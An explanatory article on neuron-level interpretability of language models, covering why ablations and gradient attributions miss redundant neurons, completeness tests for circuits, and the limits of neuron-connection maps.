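There are two reasons why removing some neurons may not change a model's answer. The first is that many neurons each contribute a little. Suppose the right answer leads by 6, and 40 neurons each add 0.3 to that lead. Because their effects add, removing one neuron reduces the lead to 5.7, and it takes 21 removals to change the answer. Gradients would identify all 40 neurons. The second reason is that the model may have two paths, each able to maintain the full lead alone. Removing every neuron on one path would then leave the lead unchanged, and gradients could miss both paths. Measuring the lead after each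 removal would distinguish these cases, but counting the neurons needed to change the answer would not. The lead would fall steadily in the first case, while in the second it would stay level until the second path began to fail.

In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. One plausible reason is that steering only requires a vector with the right effect. Detection also requires ruling out other possible causes of the same activation, which a classifier can do by combining several neurons.

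### What gradients miss

Gradient-based tracing fails most clearly when neurons back each other up. Suppose the output is *a* + *b*, capped at 1, so that it works like an OR, and both neurons have an activation of 1. The sum before the cap is 2, so a small change in either neuron doesn't change the output, and both gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients don't necessarily help. In the formula that Arora and colleagues use, only the activation of the neuron being scored changes. As *a* rises from 0 to 1 with *b* fixed at 1, the output stays at 1, so *a* still scores zero. RelP also gives zero if a ReLU imposes the limit, because it then treats that step as a plain gradient would. If both activations rose from 0 to 1 together instead, the output would increase until each reached ½, and each neuron would get half the credit.

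The starting point also matters. If both neurons in an OR are initially off, the gradients are 1 and the method finds both neurons. But starting from the off state would miss an AND, because neither neuron can produce the output without the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimates from a working model miss every connection in an OR, and that estimates from a disrupted model miss every connection in an AND, so they combine the two kinds of test.

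Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that RelP's estimates correlate highly with the effects measured by a slower method, replacing one component at a time. The slower method also misses backups, so RelP would miss them even if the correlation were perfect.

The completeness test can reveal neurons that the estimates missed. On the grammar task, removing about 200 neurons eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, so strong backups elsewhere in the model are unlikely. This result is better evidence than any attribution score. There is no comparable result for the Dallas circuit, so it could be missing redundant neurons.

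Passing both tests doesn't show how a circuit's neurons work together, because the tests keep or remove them as a group. Two hundred neurons form 19,900 pairs, and some pairs could interact strongly without affecting either score. Chen and colleagues describe an older, stricter test in which researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, then check that their outputs remain similar. The result can be unreliable if researchers try too few combinations of parts.

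Arora and colleagues also tried to map the connections between neurons by estimating how much of each neuron's activation came from each earlier neuron. They used the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each prompt, and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. So 200 neurons can be enough when the rest of the model's machinery stays in place, but a description of how neurons influence each other is hundreds of times longer.

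Even that map is simplified. Each connection is a single number, so it can't show that one neuron affects another only when a third is active. RelP also treats attention as fixed, so the map shows what information moves between words but not why. In the grammar task, it doesn't show what makes the model attend to "secretaries" rather than "cars".

### How far is this from a complete explanation?

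Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group and describe neurons, and have since built a system that automates more of the process. Such methods matter more in ordinary use than in these tests, which mostly explain the choice of one word after a short prompt. At 257 neurons per token, an explanation of a 200-token reply would have up to 51,400 neuron entries, although many neurons would presumably recur.

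Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking a model into interpretable components and describing how they interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). That has proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more tractable. The team has moved away from seeking a complete account and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

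Much of the Anthropic work that Arora and colleagues compare their own with used learned directions, so the difficulty of giving a complete account isn't specific to neurons. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. A partial circuit could still help with such an investigation by identifying the neurons behind one harmful action, even if most of the model remained unexplained.
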